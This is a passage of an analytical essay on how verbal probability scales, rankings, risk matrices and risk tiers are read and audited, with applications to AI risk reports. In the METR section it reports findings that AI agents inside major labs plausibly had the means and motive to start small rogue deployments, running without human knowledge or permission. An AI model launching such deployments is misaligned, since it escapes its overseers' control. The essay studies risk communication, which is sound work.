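Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They also argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. This second argument is weaker because, as they grant in a footnote, a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which is also the figure needed to calculate expected harm.

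They conclude that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number alone isn't such a reason. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, forecasting as research, or forecasts of AI milestones.

Some people who run forecasting tournaments share part of the diagnosis. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call existential risk a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and their response is to improve the tournaments. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Probabilities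 used this way can be useful even if they are unreliable, because they help people find out where they disagree.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a probability judgment that nobody can check. They also recommend policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible. The reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to be beneficial if the risk is high.

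Any government decision about a costly precaution treats the risk as above or below some level, even if the government declines to name a number. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. It is worth its cost if the chance without it is above 0.2%. If one panel put that chance at 0.4% and another at 3%, both estimates would justify the precaution, so the government wouldn't need to know which to believe. If the precaution cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 10% and neither estimate would justify it. At $100 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the decision would depend on which panel was right.

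## What readers take "very low" and "likely" to mean

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who co-founded the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

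Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a chart of odds. They first assigned numbers to 11 phrases, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. For their second chart, they started with the numbers and used five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues liked the chart and others laughed at it, and Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that appeared alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

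In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their memorandum to the defence secretary gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success", without stating odds, and warned that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. The landing, at the Bay of Pigs that April, failed within days. A paper on language models, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), pools several studies of the numbers people attach to such phrases and puts "fair chance" at 51%. The warning about an uprising arguably suggests a lower figure, but readers had to judge that for themselves.

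### The published scales

American intelligence agencies eventually adopted a scale. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty after the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which had used confidence language without explaining it. The scale appears in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a third scale.

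| US standard (ICD 203) | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
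| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: over 99% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The British scale has gaps, so an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to round it. The IPCC's ranges overlap. Its "likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so everything that is "very likely" is also "likely". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) removed that overlap when it adapted the IPCC's scale. In its version, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reproduces, "likely" stops at 90%.

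All three scales are coarse at the bottom, where estimates of catastrophic risk often lie. The American scale goes no lower than 1%. On the British scale, 4% and 0.01% are both a "remote chance". Yet the UK's national security risk assessment generally covers emergencies with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). One such risk could be 5,000 times as likely as another and still get the same label on the British scale.

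### Why confidence is separate from likelihood

The IPCC also rates its confidence in findings, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. It keeps this rating separate from likelihood because the same probability can have strong or weak support. Readers can't tell from a likelihood alone how easily new evidence could change it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and a second has never been tossed and could have any bias with equal plausibility. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance stays at about 50% for the first but rises to 11/12, or about 92%, for the second.

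The British system also distinguishes confidence from likelihood. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but climate reports combine them. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes an American government report that calls an increase in extreme heat "virtually certain" and adds "high confidence" in brackets.

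Readers may wrongly treat the two ratings as one and discount the first by the second. Kent noticed a similar problem with "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, multiplying them would give 56%, and the odds would fall from 3-to-1 to about 1.3-to-1. He thought that only "likely" should express the odds.

A likelihood on a published scale may not be a probability in the sense the coherence tests require. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates likelihoods with both frequentist statistics, which don't assign probabilities to hypotheses, and Bayesian statistics, which do. He concludes that the words express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method that gives normalised scores. If he is right, an auditor needs to know which method produced each likelihood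 before combining it with others.

### The numbers people give

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the IPCC's words as intended. They recruited 223 people at the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability. One group saw only the words, and another could consult the IPCC's table at any time.

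Even readers who had the table often misread the terms. For "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as under 10%, about half of each group gave a range entirely above 10%. Only 7.5% of those with the table, and 4.6% of those without it, gave a range entirely below 10%. Most people also put some terms in the wrong order. Some sentences had confusing double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

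The pattern also appears outside the United States. A later study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, used 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) reports in a summary for the IPCC, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, that every sample read the statements as closer to 50% than their authors intended. Random misreadings could explain some of this. If the intended figure is 5%, readers can guess at most five points too low but can guess 50 points too high, so even random errors raise the average.

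*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American scale on 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, using sentences from intelligence reports. The standard deviation of best estimates was 21 percentage points for "very unlikely", whose official range is only 15 points wide, and 13 points for "likely" and "very likely". On average, participants took "likely" to mean 73%. In an earlier experiment by Budescu's group using climate sentences, the average was 54%, even though the IPCC sets a higher minimum for the word than American intelligence agencies do.

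Each person may use probability words fairly consistently, but different people may mean different things by them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that several reviews reached this conclusion, although other studies found that the same person's reading also changes with context. An organisation that has learned what one analyst means by "likely" could therefore still misread another analyst's use of the word.

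None of the three scales defines "very low", a common rating in AI risk reports. In the pooled figures that put "fair chance" at 51%, "very low chance" is 14%, "low chance" is 28% and "non-negligible chance" is 60%, each from a sample of only 27. Readers of a report about catastrophes would probably choose lower numbers. Still, a rating such as Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" combines two expressions that people may take to mean very different probabilities.

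### Printing the range beside the word

Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the American scale. One group saw only the words, a second could click a link to the table, and a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the word. The fourth saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". For each answer, the researchers divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two.

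Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalises precision. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 60–75%, that range lies entirely within the official 55–80% but scores only 15/25, or 60%. They reanalysed the data, counting the share of each reader's range that lay inside the official one.

| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates in range, Wintle and colleagues |
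|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in the sentence | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The new measure raised every score, but printing the range in the sentence still worked best by a wide margin. The link did little because only 47% of the people who had it clicked on it, and those who did used it for an average of two of the eight sentences. A glossary at the back of a risk report would probably work no better.

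Even when they could see the range, readers gave a best estimate outside it about a fifth of the time. Readers did much worse with the IPCC's scale. In the international study, printing the range raised the share of best estimates within it from 27% to only 40%. The scale's overlapping ranges and readers' prior opinions about climate change may partly explain this. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that people's readings shift less towards the middle when a scale gives both ends of a range, such as "0–33%" rather than "under 33%".

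Another approach is to fit the scale to its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used American readers' answers to redraw the ranges for the IPCC's terms. In one method, they plotted the best estimates for each term and put the boundary between neighbouring terms where the curves crossed. In the other, they used people's lowest, best and highest figures to calculate how well each probability fitted each term, then assigned each probability to the term with the best average fit. When they tested the new ranges on British and Australian readers, between 40% and 50% of best estimates fell within them, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's ranges.

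For the same paper, Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and their co-authors asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted eight phrases from the American and British scales. They compared the results with those from 27 British analysts. On average, both groups put the phrases in the official order, but their interpretations did not match the numerical ranges of either scale. At the time, the two scales gave different ranges for every phrase.

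Scales fitted to popular usage are seriously limited for catastrophic risk because they don't distinguish between very low probabilities. In Ho and colleagues' revision of the IPCC scale, the lowest range is 0–15%, so no term separates 10% from 0.01%. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some terms for extreme ranges such as 0–1%, but readers would have to learn them because ordinary usage doesn't make the distinction.

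### Severity and wording

People also interpret the same probability word differently depending on the severity of the event. Budescu and colleagues cite work by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag showing this, and showing that writers and readers interpret such words differently. Wintle and colleagues give the example of a probability of infection compared with a probability of death. An assessor who calls both a minor data leak and a mass-casualty attack "unlikely" may therefore lead readers to infer two different probabilities. Someone who used the methods in the last section to fit a conversion to the leaks could not safely apply it to the attacks.

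Whether a phrase is positive or negative also affects how readers respond. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its success was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. Kent similarly worried that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would fit his chart but sound far more dismissive than the writer intended.

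### When a word can become a range

An auditor can convert a word into a range of probabilities if three conditions hold. First, the claim must specify an event, a period and a population. A 1% chance of an attack in any month becomes a 70% chance over ten years if the months are independent, so "an attack is unlikely" means little without a period. Second, the writer must publish the range that the word stands for. Third, there should be evidence that writers use the word for that range and that readers understand it that way. If only the writers follow the published range, it shows what they mean but not what readers will believe.

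Once words have ranges, the auditor can test ratings for coherence. Suppose a report describes five mutually exclusive ways in which a model could cause harm, rates each as "highly unlikely" and rates harm by any of them as "unlikely". On the British scale, these ratings are incoherent because the five probabilities must add up to at least about 50%, which is above the 25–35% range for "unlikely". With the nearest American terms, the ratings are coherent because the five could add up to as little as 25%, which is within the 20–45% range for "unlikely".

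British government documents come close to meeting the conditions. The National Risk Register assesses specific scenarios, such as a failure of the national electricity grid, and covers cyberattacks as well as other emergencies. Its percentage scores use the yardstick, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The UK government's common standards for analysts also require them to explain any probabilistic language that isn't on the yardstick. The evidence about readers is weaker. The government used academic research to choose ranges that would match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but the experiments suggest that many people would still misread a word printed without its range.

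AI companies often don't publish the probability range behind a rating, and outside reviewers may adopt the same words. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was "very low". It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own evaluations. METR judged the likelihood separately from the support for it, as intelligence analysts are supposed to do. But neither organisation gave a number for "very low", so they could agree on the label while having different probabilities in mind, like the members of Kent's board.

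### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

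This conclusion has a defined event, period and population, but no published probability range, and "plausibly" isn't a term on the American, British or IPCC scale. A reader could take it to cover a 0.01% chance, a 1% chance or an even chance. The difference matters when deciding how much to spend on monitoring. If each of 100 independent groups of agents had a 0.01% chance of starting a rogue deployment, the chance of at least one would be about 1%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 63%.

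METR could fairly answer that it was assessing what the agents were able and inclined to do, not how often they would do it. Its distinction between small and highly robust deployments is also useful without a probability. Kent reserved "possible" for such cases, to alert readers to something important whose odds nobody could estimate, though he warned that overusing the word would dull its effect. But METR also expects the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months", and checking that forecast will require a fixed measure of robustness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, changes the finding to say that agents plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a "minimal" rogue deployment. Without a scale, readers can't tell whether the new wording implies a different likelihood.

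METR discloses that companies could withdraw from the exercise without any announcement and could redact private information. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A commenter on the report's summary thought this disclosure might be its most important part, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report. A published range would still help outsiders notice if an evaluator softened its conclusions over time.

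### The case for words

The British government uses words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgments that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. Budescu and colleagues acknowledge that words can also accommodate disagreement among experts. An intelligence practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and recalls debates over "likely" and "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer. The complaint is reasonable when the reader would make the same decision at 70% and 85%, but it is less persuasive for a catastrophe, where raising the probability from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the expected harm by a hundred.

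People can also repeat numbers without their caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office overprinted the tables in red with an instruction not to use them without the cautionary text, in case someone separated the two. Someone can just as easily copy a percentage from an AI risk report onto a slide without the assumptions behind it.

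These arguments are stronger against a single figure than against a range. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that researchers consistently criticise using words alone. Budescu recommends printing a range with every probability term and letting authors narrow it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". A range can show how imprecise a judgment is and still make clear whether it means one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

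From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit tried printing numbers beside its probability terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted at first, partly because percentages might look scientifically calculated. Staff got used to the numbers, and the head of the trial reported that people paid more attention to the analysts' judgments.

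## When ranks, tiers and risk matrices can be turned into numbers

If a report doesn't say what ranges its words stand for, readers can usually still rank the risks, which is enough to decide which of two to work on first. But deciding whether a risk exceeds 1% requires a number, and readers can seldom get one from a ranking.

### Rankings that no probabilities fit

Bruno de Finetti, who devised the betting argument for coherence, also asked which rankings a probability distribution can reproduce. Suppose an assessor ranks every set of possible outcomes by likelihood, with ties allowed. In the version that van Eijck and Renne (2014) give in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, de Finetti required that:

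- the certain event ranks above the impossible one;
- no set ranks below the impossible event;
- the assessor can compare any two sets;
- if *X* is at most as likely as *Y*, and *Y* is at most as likely as *Z*, then *X* is at most as likely as *Z*;
- adding the same outcomes to two sets that contain none of them leaves the order of the two sets unchanged.

Every probability distribution produces a ranking that meets these conditions. De Finetti conjectured the converse, that every ranking that meets them fits some probability distribution. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes, exactly one of which must occur.

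| Comparison | As probabilities |
|---|---|
| {4} is less likely than {1, 3} | *p*₄ < *p*₁ + *p*₃ |
| {2, 3} is less likely than {1, 4} | *p*₂ + *p*₃ < *p*₁ + *p*₄ |
| {1, 5} is less likely than {3, 4} | *p*₁ + *p*₅ < *p*₃ + *p*₄ |
| {1, 3, 4} is less likely than {2, 5} | *p*₁ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ < *p*₂ + *p*₅ |

The left-hand sides of the four comparisons add up to 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2*p*₃ + 2*p*₄ + *p*₅, and so do the right-hand sides. The comparisons therefore require this sum to be smaller than itself, so no probabilities fit them.

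Such a ranking can still meet de Finetti's conditions, as an example built from real probabilities shows. If the five outcomes have probabilities of 4, 6, 10, 13 and 18 parts in 51, and all 32 sets are ranked by probability, the first three comparisons hold, by 13 to 14, 16 to 17 and 22 to 23. The fourth fails, because {1, 3, 4} has 27 parts and {2, 5} has 24. Reversing only that comparison keeps the order consistent, because no other set has between 24 and 27 parts. De Finetti's last condition also still holds, because the two sets share no outcome and there is no sixth outcome to add to both.

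The contradiction can still cost the assessor money. Suppose the assessor holds four tickets, one for each comparison, and each ticket pays $1 if the outcome is in the set on the left. The assessor should be willing to pay a small fee to exchange each ticket for one on the more likely set on the right. After four exchanges, the new tickets pay the same total as the old ones whichever outcome occurs, so the assessor has lost the four fees.

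Dana Scott, a logician, stated the missing condition in a convenient form in 1964. If every outcome appears as often in one list of sets, *X*₁ to *X*ₘ, as in another, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ, and each *X* is at most as likely as the *Y* with the same number, then all the pairs must be ties. A ranking fits some probability distribution if and only if it meets this condition and the first three of de Finetti's. Because the lists can be of any length, *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the requirement as an infinite list of axioms. The proof closely resembles the one for Dutch books. As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains, Scott turned each comparison into a vector and found a flat surface that separates the strict comparisons from the ties and whose tilt gives the probabilities.

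An auditor can use the linear program for coherence to test an AI risk report even though the report ranks only a handful of claims rather than every set of outcomes. The auditor writes the scores as inequalities between the claims' probabilities, and the program finds the distribution that makes the smallest gap between ranked claims as large as possible. If that gap can't be made larger than zero, no distribution fits the scores.

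### A ranking that fits usually fits too much

Suppose an AI model will cause a cyber catastrophe, a biological catastrophe or neither, and the assessor thinks "neither" is more likely than not and a cyber catastrophe is more likely than a biological one. These two judgments rank all eight possible sets of outcomes by probability. The ranking fits probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% for neither, cyber and biological, but it also fits 99.99%, 0.006% and 0.004%. Even with all eight sets ranked, the chance of a catastrophe could be anything between 0 and 50%.

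Further comparisons can narrow this if they involve events whose chances everyone accepts. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets, for example, each ticket has a 1/10,000 probability of winning. An interviewer can ask whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than one of the first 100 tickets winning. If the assessor answers "less", the interviewer asks about the first 50 tickets, and so on. An assessor who places the catastrophe between 12 and 13 tickets has put its probability between 0.12% and 0.13%. Fourteen well-chosen questions are always enough to reach a range this narrow. A lottery with more tickets narrows the range further, and in the limit only one probability fits.

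The lottery questions may require finer distinctions than an assessor can make. An assessor who can't choose between 10 tickets and 500 can be pressed to answer, but the extra precision will mean little. The resulting number is also still uncalibrated, because the lottery shows only what the assessor believes.

### Arithmetic on ratings

Assessors more often code low, medium and high ratings as 1, 2 and 3, then average or multiply the numbers. Since the ratings give only an order, any other increasing numbers would be equally legitimate, and the choice can decide which model gets the worse score. Suppose two assessors rate model A low and high, and both rate model B medium. The models' averages are equal if the ratings are coded 1, 2 and 3, but A's is higher with 1, 2 and 4, and B's is higher with 1, 3 and 4.

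| Model | Ratings | Labels 1, 2, 5: average / product | Labels 1, 4, 5: average / product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low, high | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| B | Medium, medium | 2 / 4 | 4 / 16 |

If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 5, model A is worse by both calculations, but if they are coded as 1, 4 and 5, model B is worse by both. Both codings preserve the order of the ratings, so there is no basis in the ratings for preferring one coding over the other.

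Some conclusions don't depend on which numbers someone assigns to the ratings. If one model is rated at least as high as another in every respect and higher in at least one, it ranks higher under any set of positive numbers that increase with the ratings. The median of an odd number of ratings is also the same rating whatever number someone assigns to it.

Even reversing a scale can change which risk gets priority. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiplies them. A rare disaster with likelihood 1 and severity 5 gets 5, and a more likely but moderate accident with likelihood 2 and severity 3 gets 6, so the accident has priority. If 1 is the worst score instead, the disaster gets 5 × 1 = 5 and the accident gets 4 × 3 = 12. Lower products now mean higher priority, so the disaster comes first. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports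 that the petroleum engineer Bratvold found a real case in drilling, where reversing the scale changed the order of severe losses and blowout prevention.

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers routinely multiply a severity rank from 1 to 10 by other ranks to get a "risk priority number" (discussed in Krisper, 2021, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*).

Adding ranks is nearly right when each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The ranks are then roughly logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities. The hazard analysis in the car industry's safety standard adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all on roughly logarithmic scales. But the result is coarse. If each step on a likelihood scale and a severity scale is a factor of ten, two risks with identical ranks can differ nearly a hundredfold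 in expected harm, and one risk is certain to be larger than another only if the sum of its ranks is at least two higher.

Vague boundaries between ranks add to the error. Krisper notes that in the car standard, one exposure rank covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. It's unclear which rank applies to a situation that occurs six times a year. The choice matters because moving a borderline case from the top integrity level to the one below can halve the development effort.

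### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a risk level, often shown in green, yellow or red. Organisations use matrices to assess many kinds of risk, including those from terrorism, road building and climate change. However, Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous evidence that they improve decisions.

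Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One cause is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, using an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. An ounce counts as negligible severity, so the matrix rates the first leak "medium". Ten pounds counts as marginal or critical, so the second leak is rated "high". But the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The ranking is wrong because the matrix assesses the severity of a single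 spill and has no frequency category high enough to reflect 840 spills a week.

Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his construction. The matrix classes likelihood and severity as either low or high. It rates a hazard low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The likelihood of every hazard is a constant minus its severity. For example, likelihood and severity could both run from 0 to 1, with a constant of 0.75 and categories that divide at 0.5.

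| Severity | Likelihood | Matrix rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard rated medium has a product of at most 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a product of at least 0.125. Tossing a coin to choose the larger of a medium and a low risk would be right half the time, while following the matrix would be wrong every time.

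The frequency and severity of real hazards are often negatively correlated, though not perfectly. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because risk managers have already made the most serious hazards rare. AI misuse probably follows the same pattern, with many small frauds and few or no catastrophes.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the conditions favoured Cox's problem. The infections rated "low" differed in calculated risk by a factor of 1,000, which is severe range compression. But no infection rated "medium" had a smaller risk than one rated "low". Vatanpour and colleagues got a reversal only by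 adding four invented infections that fitted the overall trend. The matrix rated two of these "medium", although their estimated risks were 0.21 and 0.5, and rated a real virus with a risk of 10 "low".

Their matrix used logarithmic scales for both frequency and severity, which probably helped. The sample was also small, at twelve infections, and severity was a matter of judgment. Still, the result suggests that a well-designed matrix with wide categories can separate risks that are orders of magnitude apart, though it can't reliably separate risks that are close together.

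Many risk matrices are poorly designed. The Society of Petroleum Engineers summarises a review in which most of the papers examined had coloured cells inconsistently, so that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. Better graphics help only to a limited extent. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a design whose cells grow as the risk increases, which the British government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used this design to compare risks still got 7 of 18 questions wrong.

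Krisper would abandon matrices and have assessors estimate ranges for the actual quantities. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep them as one input to decisions, but not the deciding one. A matrix is quick to fill in, and it makes a group discuss where each hazard belongs. If a security engineer rates model theft "likely" and a manager rates it "unlikely", they can discuss the disagreement before anyone multiplies the scores. That discussion justifies drawing a matrix in a meeting, but not using the colour of a cell to decide whether to release a model.

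### Risk tiers in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies use any of these methods. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for such models have applied since August 2025 and been enforceable since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

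Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may express its estimate of a risk's probability and severity as a score such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a matrix entry with ranges of percentages and euros. The last format is much more useful to an auditor because it gives a range for the expected loss. For example, a 1–10% chance of €1–10 billion in damage means an expected loss of between €10 million and €1 billion. That range is wide, but anyone can compare it with a limit or another company's estimate. "Unlikely" and "high impact" allow neither comparison unless the company defines the words.

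The company must also define risk tiers in advance and use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though they may also incorporate risk estimates, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. As CSET points out, companies choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but fixing the tiers beforehand stops them from adjusting that level when they want to release a model. Companies must also add a safety margin that accounts for the assessment's possible limitations, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". To account for that accuracy properly, a company would need to record its predictions and check their calibration.

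The code therefore asks companies to estimate harm but lets them set limits on capabilities. METR's template for complying with the code includes a sample tier for cyber offence that describes the kind of attack a model can execute autonomously. To justify such a tier, a company has to explain why the risk below it is acceptable, which requires some account of how capability leads to harm.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report on an expert meeting held by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative to discuss better standards. They define tiers by expected harm. In their example, a company might accept an 85% chance of minor harm or a 1% chance of serious harm, but not a 95% chance of minor harm or a 5% chance of serious harm. They recommend defining tiers with numbers where the risk can be modelled, with scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain, and with capabilities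 only where scenarios also fail. They consider cybersecurity a promising place to start with numbers because it has established methods, a record of past attacks and systems for reporting new ones, but damage to fundamental rights seems to them inherently hard to quantify.

### Replacing ratings with elicited probabilities

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this for cyberattacks. Murray and several co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and their general method appears in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates

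expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

All four factors are on ratio scales, so multiplying them is meaningful. Multiplying them also shows how modest increases compound. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 attackers, 12 attempts, 8% and $220,000, the expected damage rises to about $25 million a year. No factor has risen by more than 60%, and several might have kept the same verbal rating, but the total is about two and a half times as large.

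Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using past incidents, industry data and expert review. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, to divide each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities. To avoid treating the steps as independent, they asked for each probability assuming the previous step had worked.

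Murray and colleagues next linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For selected tasks in order of difficulty, experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to that one. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task, but BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings with a Borda count, which adds up each task's positions. They used the combined ranking only to order the tasks, and had an expert check part of it.

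Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each factor at each level of difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set. A model with ten factors and five levels needs 50 such estimates from each expert, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

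Finally, they fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and ran a simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves links between that person's estimates, such as a pessimist's high figures for both attackers and damage. Thousands of runs would give a distribution of annual damage instead of a single rating.

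### What the models found

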